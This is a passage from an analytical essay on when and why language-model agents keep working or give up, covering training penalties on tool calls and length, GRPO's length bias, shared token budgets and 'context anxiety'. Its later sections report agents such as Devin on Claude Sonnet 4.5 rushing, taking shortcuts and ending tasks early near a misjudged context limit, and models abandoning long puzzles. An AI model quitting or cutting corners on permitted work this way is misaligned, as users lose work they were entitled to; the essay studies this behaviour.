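A limit may also count something other than what the operator pays for. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the training of a model that can start several subagents in parallel. The developers limited its "critical steps", which are the main agent's steps plus, at each stage, those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents that take 4, 8 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 11 steps, although the operator pays for 23. If training is the source of effort cost, the other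 12 steps should have almost no effort cost for this agent.

### Penalties on length and tool calls

Composer 2's training included an actual penalty. Cursor's formula for it is:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens the model writes or receives from tools, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while k and q control the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of x adds (1 + kx)^(−q) to the effort cost, an amount that starts at 1 and falls as the run goes on. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the hundredth unit adds about a tenth as much as the first. Cursor wanted the model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones, and reports that the model learned efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once.

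A falling rate also makes an agent more persistent the longer it has worked. In the example of the failing test, an agent facing a constant penalty of 0.05 per attempt should quit after 21 failures. If the penalty starts at that rate but falls along Cursor's curve with k = 1 and q = 0.5, the agent should quit after 45. An observer might mistake this for a sunk cost effect, although the agent would only be following the penalties used in its training. Composer 2 was also built from Kimi K2.5, so any tendencies it has about when to stop come from two developers' training.

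Length penalties often treat right and wrong answers differently. A developer might grade each response by where its length L falls between the shortest and longest responses to the same question:

0.5 − (L − Lmin)/(Lmax − Lmin)

Correct responses receive this amount in full, and wrong ones receive it only when it is negative. A wrong answer therefore gains nothing by being short but can lose up to 0.5 by being long. This discourages the model from prolonging a failing attempt without rewarding it for failing quickly.

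Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, penalised tool calls instead of length. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls with the number of calls m. In one version the factor is cos(mπ/(2m + c)), where c controls how steeply it falls. They set c to 4 for search tasks, which gives these rewards:

| Tool calls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
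| Correct answer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that would be right 80% of the time without searching should therefore search only if searching would raise that to more than 92%. A second version compares m with n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far, and gives the full reward when m equals n. Trained with this version, Qwen2.5-7B made 73.1% fewer searches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, than a model trained without the penalty. It answered 36.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.0% for the other model.

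Wang and colleagues multiplied the two rewards because, when they added them, the model scored higher by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. The table shows how this can happen. If the factor were a separate bonus, a wrong answer with no calls would earn 1, while four calls with a 40% chance of success would earn 0.9 on average, so the model would score higher by not trying.

But multiplying also removes any reason to give up. A failed run earns zero whether it made no calls or four, and a success on the last call still earns 0.5. Like discounting, OTC-PO can therefore train a model to finish in fewer calls without giving it a reason to abandon a hopeless task.

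Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, give failed runs a small reward that depends on what they found. They first estimate how many calls each training task needs. A correct run then earns:

1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the discount factor. The term u is the number of calls divided by the estimate, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the run never found. Repeated calls count twice. When γ is 1 and u is close to 1, an extra call lowers the reward by about 0.05 on a task that needs ten calls and by 0.17 on one that needs three. A failed run earns less than a third as much, in proportion to the evidence it found, so once it has found some, further calls that find nothing reduce its reward.

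The training reduced the number of very long failures. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files, with a cap of 20 calls. Before their training, 15.6% of runs used all 20 calls, and almost all of those runs ended in wrong answers. Afterwards, 1.4% or 3.4% of runs used all 20, depending on the price setting.

### Training that favours long failures

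Training can also make failures longer without anyone intending it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several responses to each question. Training then makes the tokens of the better ones more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that the strength of this push depends on length. For response i, with reward Rᵢ and a length of Lᵢ tokens, the push on each token is proportional to:

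(Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R) × 1/Lᵢ

If half the responses are correct, the first factor is 1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one. Each token of a wrong response then gets a push of −0.01 if the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and it encourages short correct responses more than long ones.

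Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with and without this bias. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was no longer rising much. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the divisions by length and by std(R). It stopped this excess growth and made wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks substantially shorter. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found the division by length in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

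Other results also suggest that wrong answers are the source of the added length. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), hard training questions make responses grow longer until the model can solve most of those questions. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effects largely cancel out in GRPO but are stronger in GSPO, a later method. Cursor considered the bias important enough to drop the division by length for Composer 2.

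Most of this evidence concerns the length of single responses, so the effect on how many turns an agent takes is less certain. Still, the bias shows that the view can't be about the reward alone. Short and long failures receive the same reward in these experiments, but the training procedure uses that reward in a way that, in effect, encourages longer failures. Correcting the bias removes this encouragement but doesn't discourage extra length, so a developer who wants the agent to economise still needs a penalty.

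### Penalties that cut useful work

A penalty strong enough to change an agent's behaviour may also remove tool calls it needed. In a preliminary test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could run code while solving problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Training with OTC-PO, which penalises tool calls, reduced its average number of calls from 2.0 to 0.6, and its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. On Bamboogle, a set of questions outside the training data, a mild search penalty reduced Qwen2.5-7B's searches from 3.64 to 1.83, and its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 39.1%. A stronger version reduced searches to 0.78, and accuracy fell to 25.0%. About half the original searches therefore seem to have been unnecessary, but removing roughly another quarter seems to have taken away some that the model needed.

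Later methods reduce these losses by penalising calls more on easy questions than on hard ones. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports 44.4% fewer calls on AIME 2024 and accuracy 6.6 percentage points higher than without its penalty. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), such a penalty reduced calls by 18–25% and raised average scores by 7–10% compared with ordinary GRPO, for three models of three to eight billion parameters.

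Ye and colleagues saw a much worse outcome when they trained Qwen3.5-27B with OTC-PO. After 300 training steps, the model almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. The method lowers its target number of calls whenever the model finds a correct answer with fewer, so the pressure to avoid calls increases as the model improves. Once no attempt in a group makes a call, comparing the attempts can't reveal that a call would have helped. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues added a successful tool-using run from another source to each group.

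Their own method avoided the collapse but still sometimes cut too many calls. A judge model classified 21% of the calls the method removed on GAIA as necessary. On 2Wiki, whose questions mostly need two facts, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the higher of two price settings. The model had learned the price from tasks that typically needed more calls, and it applied that price to questions with few calls to spare. An operator would see an agent that quits too early, though it was behaving roughly as trained.

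### Prices in training and prices in the prompt

The main objection to this view is that models learn about cost from more than penalties. The human text they train on is full of people giving up on bugs, complaining about bills and deciding that something is good enough. An agent can also be told to be quick. A harness can even impose a cost without training, as Fang and colleagues' controller does. When they removed the controller's parts one at a time, they found that its budget-dependent penalty contributed most of the improvement.

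A defender of this view can set the controller aside because it decides for the model. Human text is harder to dismiss, since predicting it is also training, and a model may well learn a habit of stopping from it. The defender can reply that a habit isn't a cost unless the model stops sooner when a step costs more. Developers also reward models for following instructions, so a model that works less when told to may be doing what its training rewarded. This last reply is plausible, but it can explain away almost any result, so the view is testable only if one can say beforehand what the training rewarded.

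This view predicts that an agent's persistence should depend on the penalty in its training and not on a price stated in the prompt, unless training also rewarded attention to stated prices. Even a penalty may not be enough, since the model Ding and colleagues trained also needed estimates of the file format.

Ye and colleagues come closest to testing this view directly. They put a low-effort or high-effort tag in the prompt and, during training, penalized each call more under the low-effort tag. For comparison, they trained a version with the same penalty under both tags, and also gave the tags to Qwen3.5-9B without any of this training. The results are for GAIA.

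| Extra training | Prompt | Average calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No tag | 8.26 | 40.2% |
| None | Stated call budget | 8.50 | 35.4% |
| None | Low effort | 7.01 | 37.0% |
| None | High effort | 7.77 | 40.6% |
| Same price under both tags | Low effort | 4.07 | 39.2% |
| Same price under both tags | High effort | 4.91 | 40.6% |
| Higher price under the low tag | Low effort | 3.42 | 39.8% |
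| Higher price under the low tag | High effort | 4.44 | 43.8% |

The overall number of calls supports the view. Training with a price roughly halved it, while stating a budget in the prompt didn't reduce it at all. The difference between the two tags supports the view less well. With the low tag, the model made 0.76 fewer calls than with the high tag when it had no extra training, 0.84 fewer when both tags had the same price, and 1.02 fewer when the prices differed. The average number of calls varied by 0.15 to 0.30 between repeated runs, so the last increase could be chance. Most of the gap therefore comes from the wording of the tags, which affected the model even when the reward treated both tags the same. Qwen3.5 had already been trained by its developer, so it could have learned what "low effort" means from human text, from rewards for following instructions, or from both.

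## The view that opportunity cost needs competing activities

The common rule includes two costs, effort and the value of the best alternative. On one view of agents, they usually have no alternative to give up. An agent may give up nothing by spending 300 turns on a bug, whereas a programmer who spends the evening on the same bug gives up dinner, sleep or progress on another bug.

### An agent with nothing else to do

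A typical agent has one task, and its run ends when the task does. It has no other use for the time or tokens it saves by finishing early. The next task usually starts with a fresh history, so the agent carries nothing forward to it.

Copying the model removes most of the remaining competition between activities. If a second job arrives while an agent is working, the operator can start another copy without affecting the first run, whereas a person would have to do the jobs one after the other.

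In these conditions, Kurzban's effort signal has no opportunity cost to track, because no other task competes for the model's computation. A language model computes only when the harness calls it, so it can't daydream between calls as an idle person can.

Charnov's rule fails in a similar way. In the earlier foraging example, the best stay rose from 5.7 to 9.7 minutes when the next patch was farther away. With 1,000 minutes of travel, the best stay is about 27 minutes, and by then less than 0.05 units of the patch's original 10 units of food are left. With no other patch, an animal following the rule never leaves while any food remains.

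If training hasn't given the agent an effort cost either, both costs in the rule are zero, and the agent should continue as long as it has any chance of success. No amount of persistence would then be fruitless from its point of view, even if the person paying disagreed. This argument is hard to fault for a single request with a generous budget. The replies to it are that continuing does displace other things, either within the task or for other people.

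### Sub-tasks that share a budget

The best reply is that one job often has several parts that draw on the same budget. Say an agent has 100,000 tokens for two equally valuable bugs, one easy and one hard, and must decide in advance how many to spend on each, as it would when giving them to two subagents. With b thousand tokens, the chance of a repair is 1 − e^(−b/20) for the easy bug and 1 − e^(−b/60) for the hard one. The expected number of repairs is highest when another thousand tokens would help equally on either bug. If the easy bug gets x thousand, that means:

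(1/20) e^(−x/20) = (1/60) e^(−(100 − x)/60)

The solution is about 41,500 tokens for the easy bug and 58,500 for the hard one.

| Tokens for easy / hard bug | Chance of repair, easy / hard | Expected repairs | Gain from 1,000 more tokens, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 / 0 | 99% / 0% | 0.99 | 0.0003 / 0.0167 |
| 70,000 / 30,000 | 97% / 39% | 1.36 | 0.0015 / 0.0101 |
| 50,000 / 50,000 | 92% / 57% | 1.48 | 0.0041 / 0.0072 |
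| **41,500 / 58,500** | 87% / 62% | **1.50** | **0.0063 / 0.0063** |
| 20,000 / 80,000 | 63% / 74% | 1.37 | 0.0184 / 0.0044 |

At the best split of tokens between the two bugs, the shadow price is about 0.006 repairs per thousand tokens. That is also the opportunity cost of spending another thousand on the easy bug, since those tokens would have added as many repairs if spent on the hard one. If a repair is worth $10, that cost is about 6 cents. Adding a second hard bug raises the shadow price to 0.0095 and cuts the easy bug's share to about 33,000 tokens. The view is right about an agent that has only one task and more tokens than it can use, because the shadow price is then zero.

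The two bugs may also be parts of one job that is useless unless both are fixed. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses this case with the same kind of success curve, but multiplies the chances of success instead of adding them. The best split in the example then moves to about 37,500 and 62,500.

But a shared budget doesn't always give the agent a reason to abandon a bug. With these curves, the chance of fixing an unsolved bug in the next thousand tokens never falls. An agent that could see each repair succeed, and wasn't bound by a preset split of the budget, should therefore work on the easy bug until it was fixed and spend whatever was left on the hard one. It would average about 1.71 repairs. The agent has a reason to give up partway only if the chance of a fix falls as its attempts fail, as it did with the failing test.

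*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide one token budget among many questions. It assumes that the first tokens spent on a question achieve nothing, that progress then comes quickly, and that further tokens eventually stop helping. The best policy sets a single shadow price for the whole batch and gives no tokens to a question whose expected benefit is less than the price of all the tokens it would use, which the paper calls "rational abandonment". If the price were 0.006 successes per thousand tokens, a question that needed 60,000 tokens for a 30% chance of success would displace about 0.36 successes elsewhere, so the policy would skip it. When tokens were scarce, the paper's method achieved up to three times the accuracy of an equal split.

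In Wan and colleagues' system, an outside program calculates the price and sets the limits. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) asked models to plan for themselves. They gave 20 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, pools of about 30 problems. For each pool, a model got half the tokens it had used earlier to attempt every problem. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allot to each. They scored the plans against the earlier attempts, on a scale where a random order gets 0 and perfect knowledge gets 1.

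The plans averaged 0.10 when the token amounts were only advisory. When a problem counted as failed if its allocation was too small, the average fell to −0.60. Giving every chosen problem an equal share of the tokens would have closed 57% of the gap between the two scores. The problems did compete for tokens, but the models divided the tokens worse than an equal split, which ignores differences between the problems.

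Two copies of the agent can work on the two bugs at once, so the bugs no longer compete for time, but they still compete for the same 100,000 tokens. Separate budgets remove that competition, and some agents have them. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta note that the coding agent SWE-agent works with a preassigned cost budget for each issue. If money left over from one issue can't be spent on the next, giving up early on the first leaves no more money for the second.

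### Restarting, handing over and reporting failure

An agent with a single task and no sub-tasks still has alternatives to continuing its current attempt. It can start over, hand the work to a stronger model, or report that it has failed.

A fresh attempt is the closest thing to Charnov's next patch. Imagine an agent that spends c turns reading the code before each attempt. Half its attempts start from a correct diagnosis and succeed with a 10% chance per turn, and the other half start from a wrong one and can't succeed. If it starts again after t failed turns, the average number of turns to a repair is:

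(2c + t)/(1 − 0.9^t) + 10

When reading takes 5 turns, the agent should start again after 11 failures, and it needs about 41 turns in all. When reading takes 20 turns, it should start again after 19 failures, and it needs about 78. The more turns it takes to start again, the longer the agent should keep trying first, just as an animal should stay longer in a patch when the next one is far away.

The formula assumes that all attempts are alike. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) points out that a second attempt may use information from the first or run on a different model. Either can make leaving the first attempt more attractive.

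In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) studied when a cheap model should permanently hand an unfinished task to a stronger one. Switching at once loses the savings from using the cheap model, but switching late may leave too little room to recover. Their program, rather than the cheap model, decides when to switch. It adds up warning signs such as repeated actions and stalled progress, and switches when the total is high enough for the kind of task. This method solved 159 of 274 tasks from ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text-based world, compared with 137 at a similar cost when the switch came at a fixed step. The value of switching depends on the state of the attempt, though the exact moment may matter less, since switching at nearby steps could work as well.

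Almost any agent can report failure, but this is the weakest of the three as an opportunity cost. A fixed payoff for reporting, like the one for abstaining in Davidov and colleagues' rule, is still available later. Delaying the report has an opportunity cost only if the report loses value with time, perhaps because a user is waiting for it or because the run might reach its limit before the agent reports. By contrast, a fresh attempt needs some of the turns that the current attempt would use.

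### The operator's other uses

The operator usually has other uses for the computation even when the agent doesn't. A provider may serve millions of people with limited hardware, and computation used on a hopeless bug can't serve anyone else. If the operator can buy more tokens, their price already covers this loss, and adding a separate opportunity cost would count it twice. A further cost arises only when capacity is limited.

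The user's time is often worth more than the tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) looked at tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro that the models always solved, and valued the user's waiting time at the average wage. At its highest effort level, GPT-5.6-sol cost $1.24 per task in provider charges and $4.62 once waiting was included. Across the models and effort levels compared, waiting made up about 58–98% of the total cost. This method probably overstates the cost of waiting for many users, who can do something else while an agent runs.

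These opportunity costs are real and can be large, but they fall on people. As with the price of tokens, the agent responds to them only if someone tells it about them or trains it to take them into account. The reply therefore shows that an agent can waste something valuable by continuing, but not that the agent itself has anything to lose.

### Training with somewhere else to go

Neural networks can learn to act on an opportunity cost if their training includes alternatives. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents that aren't language models. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) put agents in a simulated field with two patches. The reward for being in a patch fell by about 1% per step, and entering one patch restored the other. The agents could see from a patch's colour how depleted it was, but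 nobody gave them a rule for when to leave.

All 12 agents had the same design, with three trained at each of four discount settings. They learned to leave a patch before it was empty, after 122 steps on average, and stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between patches. They also stayed 15.8 steps longer than they would have under Charnov's rule.

Discounting explains most of that delay. An agent that leaves a patch gets no reward until it reaches the next one, and discounting reduces the value of those later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 58 steps away, about the average trip between patches, counts for 56% of its value; with 0.999, it counts for 94%. The agents that discounted least came closest to Charnov's rule. When Wispinski and colleagues compared each agent with the best policy for its own discount factor, the agents stayed an average of only 0.9 steps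 too long, which could be due to chance. However, errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average, because the agents stayed too long when the patches were close together and left too soon when they were farthest apart.

Other reinforcement-learning agents have done less well. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) compared three learning methods in a two-dimensional version of the task. DreamerV2, which learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions, left patches close to the time given by Charnov's rule, though usually a little late. PPO and R2D2 make no such predictions. PPO stayed far too long, and R2D2 failed to learn the task.

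Fonseca and colleagues conclude that good timing comes from the ability to anticipate. Kilpatrick and colleagues report a related argument, that learning without a model of the environment can't account for common features of how animals leave patches. But Wispinski and colleagues' agents did well without such a model after 120 million training steps. Fonseca and colleagues trained theirs for 1.5 million steps and didn't tune any of their methods, so PPO's long stays may reflect too little training or poor settings. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* notes that most studies find overstaying in people, other primates and rodents too.

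Another kind of training penalizes the learner directly for the time it takes. *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning* (2016) describes R-learning, in which the learner estimates its average reward per step and subtracts that from every reward it receives, instead of discounting. The subtraction works like a step penalty, except that its size depends on how much reward the learner could get elsewhere, so the penalty grows when the surroundings offer more reward.

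These agents could learn the value of leaving because reward from the next patch counted toward the same episode's total. A language-model agent that trains on one task per episode gets no more reward after it stops. If it never learns to value alternatives, that is probably because it had none during training.

Language models can train on competing tasks too. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on three mathematics problems at a time, with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens and no penalty for length. A long answer to one problem could leave too little room for the others. After training, the models used 16–63% fewer tokens on single problems than before. The 4-billion-parameter model became more accurate on all five benchmarks, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on three of them.

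If competition between the problems caused this, models trained under an opportunity cost can keep saving tokens even when they have nothing else to spend them on. But three problems sharing 5,120 tokens get only about 1,700 each, and training on single problems with a limit that tight might also have taught the models to be brief.

### Changing what is waiting

A researcher could test this view by giving an agent the same task each time, varying the number and value of the tasks waiting behind it, and checking whether the agent quits sooner when those tasks are more numerous or valuable. In the example of the failing test, another job worth 15 cents moved the best stopping point from 35 failures to 27, and one worth 30 cents should move it to 21.

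Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ConPress*, did something similar with mathematics questions, keeping one question fixed and adding others to the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on the original question was 48% shorter with one extra question and 67% shorter with seven. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reductions were 51% and 63%.

The difficulty of the extra question made little difference. Adding "1+1=?" shortened the reasoning by 43% and 49% in the two models, while adding a hard question shortened it by 49% and 46%. Answering "1+1=?" takes almost no tokens and so displaces almost nothing, which means an opportunity cost should hardly have changed the reasoning. Asking for concise reasoning shortened it by only about 24%.

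Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found the same pattern in larger models. When they put 15 questions in a prompt instead of one, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 used an average of 710 reasoning tokens per question, down from 2,950, and accuracy rose slightly. *DRQA* (2025) calls this effect "resource competition pressure". Srivastava and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the shared space may push the model to be brief, short early answers may set the style for later ones, or the model may take a list as a sign that no single question needs exhaustive work. They didn't separate these explanations, and only the first resembles an opportunity cost.

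In these experiments the models reasoned more briefly about questions they still answered, so they didn't give up on them. A closer test would use an agent that keeps failing at its task and show it the same list of waiting tasks in two conditions. In one, the waiting tasks would draw on the agent's own budget. In the other, the agent would be told that another copy will do them with its own budget. Continuing would use up budget needed for the waiting tasks only in the first condition, so an agent that quit equally early in both would be reacting to the list rather than to an opportunity cost.

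## The view that agents imitate human responses to scarcity

On this view, agents act as if effort and scarcity mattered because they learned from human text how people behave when time, money or space runs short. The text an agent reads only has to resemble a situation in which people hurry or give up, even if the agent faces no real cost and its training included no step penalty. For example, when an extra question as easy as "1+1=?" shortens a model's reasoning, the model may be responding to a list of questions the way people do.

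The argument for this view starts with pretraining. To predict the next post in a forum thread about a bug, a model has to predict when the writer will give up, which depends on the hour, the deadline and the number of failed attempts. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, but they can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, suggest that the model draws on its knowledge of human behaviour to play the role. After 30 failed tests, an agent with little room left in its context window may be in a situation its developer didn't cover, so it may draw on the many accounts people have written of similar situations.

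If agents imitate human responses to scarcity, their behavior should depend more on their estimates of their limits than on the actual limits. We should expect an agent to hurry when it wrongly estimates that it has almost run out of space. Wording should also matter, so "we're almost out of time" should have an effect that a bare number conveying the same information does not.

### Hurrying near a misjudged limit

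The best-known case comes from Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, wrote that the model managed its own work so differently that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. A longer company post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gave the details and introduced the term "context anxiety". *The model that learned to worry* summarises Cognition's finding that the model rushed as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, taking shortcuts and finishing tasks early. The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were oddly precise.

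Cognition enabled a context window of one million tokens but let the agent use only part of it, and the agent stopped hurrying. Since the agent could not use the extra tokens, the change must have come from the limit it perceived. This fits the imitation view well, but it is one company's account of one model, and Cognition did not report how often the behaviour occurred.

Anthropic, which makes the model, ran into the same problem in its own long coding runs. It first tried compaction, in which the harness summarises earlier history to free up space, but Sonnet 4.5 still stopped work too early. Anthropic had to clear the context entirely and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone in Claude Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". The two models presumably learned from much the same human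 text, so that text can't be the whole explanation. Later training probably strengthened the tendency in one or weakened it in the other.

The small study *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* tested stated and real limits separately on Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt falsely stated that about 500 tokens remained, the model's plans were 35% shorter relative to its code, and all its answers were still correct. When the experimenter capped answers at 250 tokens without telling the model, it didn't shorten them, and the cap cut off 82% of them. This suggests that a false limit can change how much a model plans, but the prompt also told the model to be efficient, which might have been enough by itself.

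Other agents largely ignore a budget they are shown. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (November 2026), Nabi, Alam and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-Coder-30B its budget without enforcing it changed little, while enforcing the budget without telling the model cut the share of bugs it fixed by 20 percentage points.

### Words that suggest urgency

A negotiation experiment compares the effects of wording and information more cleanly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes, with each message using up the time it would take to speak. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest learned the time limit only at the start, it closed 12 of 300 deals. With a countdown at every turn, it closed 97. When the experimenters replaced the countdown with a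 reminder that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to "act with urgency", the agents closed even more deals, although this message did not include how much time was left.

The same model closed 98–100% of deals when the limit was a number of turns, so inability to bargain doesn't explain the failures. The imitation view predicts the improvement with urgent wording, but the agents may simply have followed "act with urgency" as an instruction. A different instruction also helped one model in a later run. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to work out the remaining time for itself raised its closing rate from 2% to 36%, more than the countdown did, though the same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate.

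People who rush usually make more mistakes, so models that faithfully copied human hurry should make more mistakes too. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), urgent wording made nearly all the models tested use fewer tokens, but their accuracy on easier questions barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, five of six models became more accurate. The models seem to have copied the brevity of people in a hurry without copying their mistakes.

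*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026) found that the effect of pressure depends heavily on how it is introduced in a conversation. It measured how strongly seven models preferred a smaller reward soon to a larger one later. Explicit pressure wording raised the measure 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up in the same conversation. A scenario that described strain without mentioning pressure raised it only 1.4-fold, and that effect disappeared when answer sets in which the model chose the same letter every time were removed. People under strain don't need to hear the word "pressure" to react to it, so the models seem to be responding to a conversational cue more than imitating how people behave in such a situation. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) examined whether models under pressure distort information or take risky actions,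 and likewise found that most forms of pressure had little effect and the rest had effects in different directions.

### Abandoning the Tower of Hanoi

In July 2026, researchers at MIT published *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of context anxiety. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The puzzles ranged from 2 disks (3 moves) to 12 disks (4,095 moves), with 30 puzzles for each size tested.

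A judge model then checked each model's reasoning for claims that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Igbinedion and colleagues attributed a failure to anxiety if the model made such a claim and gave up, and to lack of capability if it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Failures attributed to anxiety | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% | 68% |
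| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 61% |

The models that gave up least weren't consistently the most accurate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rank for giving up is also surprising, because Cognition and Anthropic had found that it hurried. Refusing to write out a very long answer and rushing near the end of a long run may be different behaviours called by the same name.

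When the reasoning contained such statements, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than in the same model's other attempts with the same number of disks. Correct answers were 54% longer when the reasoning contained them. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was again lower with these statements, but correct answers were shorter, so the statements aren't consistently linked to answer length.

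Igbinedion and colleagues hypothesise that models give up before making a real attempt because they wrongly expect the puzzle to need too many tokens. Models that had expressed worry overestimated their token use by about 24%, while models that had not expressed worry underestimated it by 19%.

But the experimenters asked for these estimates after the model had finished its answer, by showing it its own solution and asking it to count the tokens. The explanation requires a forecast made before the model gave up, and forecasting is a separate ability from counting. A gap in the estimates could also arise without any anxiety, because a model that has abbreviated its answer is counting a different kind of text from one that has written out a thousand moves.

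Attributing failures to anxiety is also problematic, because it depends on what the model writes and how a judge reads it. On a sample of 50 reasoning texts, a panel of six judge models agreed only moderately with three people (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The people agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.48. The panel flagged 21% of the texts that the people considered free of worry. For three of the six models tested, that false-alarm rate is higher than the share of failures attributed to anxiety. The main results also come from a single judge rather than the panel.

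Some of the worry may also have been correct. By the study's estimate, a move takes about 25 tokens in Claude's encoding, so a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens. The Claude models had a limit of 64,000, so they would have been right to decline to write it. The estimate may be too high, since the study also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of these puzzles. For most other models, the same solution takes about 53,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had limits of 60,000, which would leave them fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning if reasoning counts towards the limit.

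The study's fine-tuning experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that solved puzzles with an even number of disks without expressing worry, then tested it on puzzles with an odd number. The share of attempts expressing worry fell from 28% to 12% with 5 disks, and from 63% to 34% with 7. This drop means little by itself, because a model trained on text without such statements will write fewer of them. But the fine-tuned model also reasoned for up to 38,000 tokens before failing, while the original often gave up early.

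The model's score on the 5-disk puzzles rose from 23 out of 30 to 25. A comparison model trained on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, solved only 14. Neither model had trained on the smallest grids, where the score before training was 1 out of 30. The first model solved 9 of these and the comparison model 7, so most of that gain came from training on correct examples of any kind. The results suggest that giving up is partly a learned habit that training on other examples can replace. This is consistent with the imitation view, but also with any other account of how the model learned the habit.

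### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

Researchers had already argued over this question in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable difficulty. At first the models reasoned for longer as the puzzles got harder. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, they began to reason for less, although they were well below their length limits (64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models). Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning effort has a limit that allowing more tokens doesn't raise.

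*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the results show that models have some awareness of their output limits, and that the tests failed to separate reasoning from writing out a long answer. A model that recognises that it can't print thousands of moves has little reason to work them all out. Further reasoning would not make the answer fit, so it would be wrong to say that the model gave up too early.

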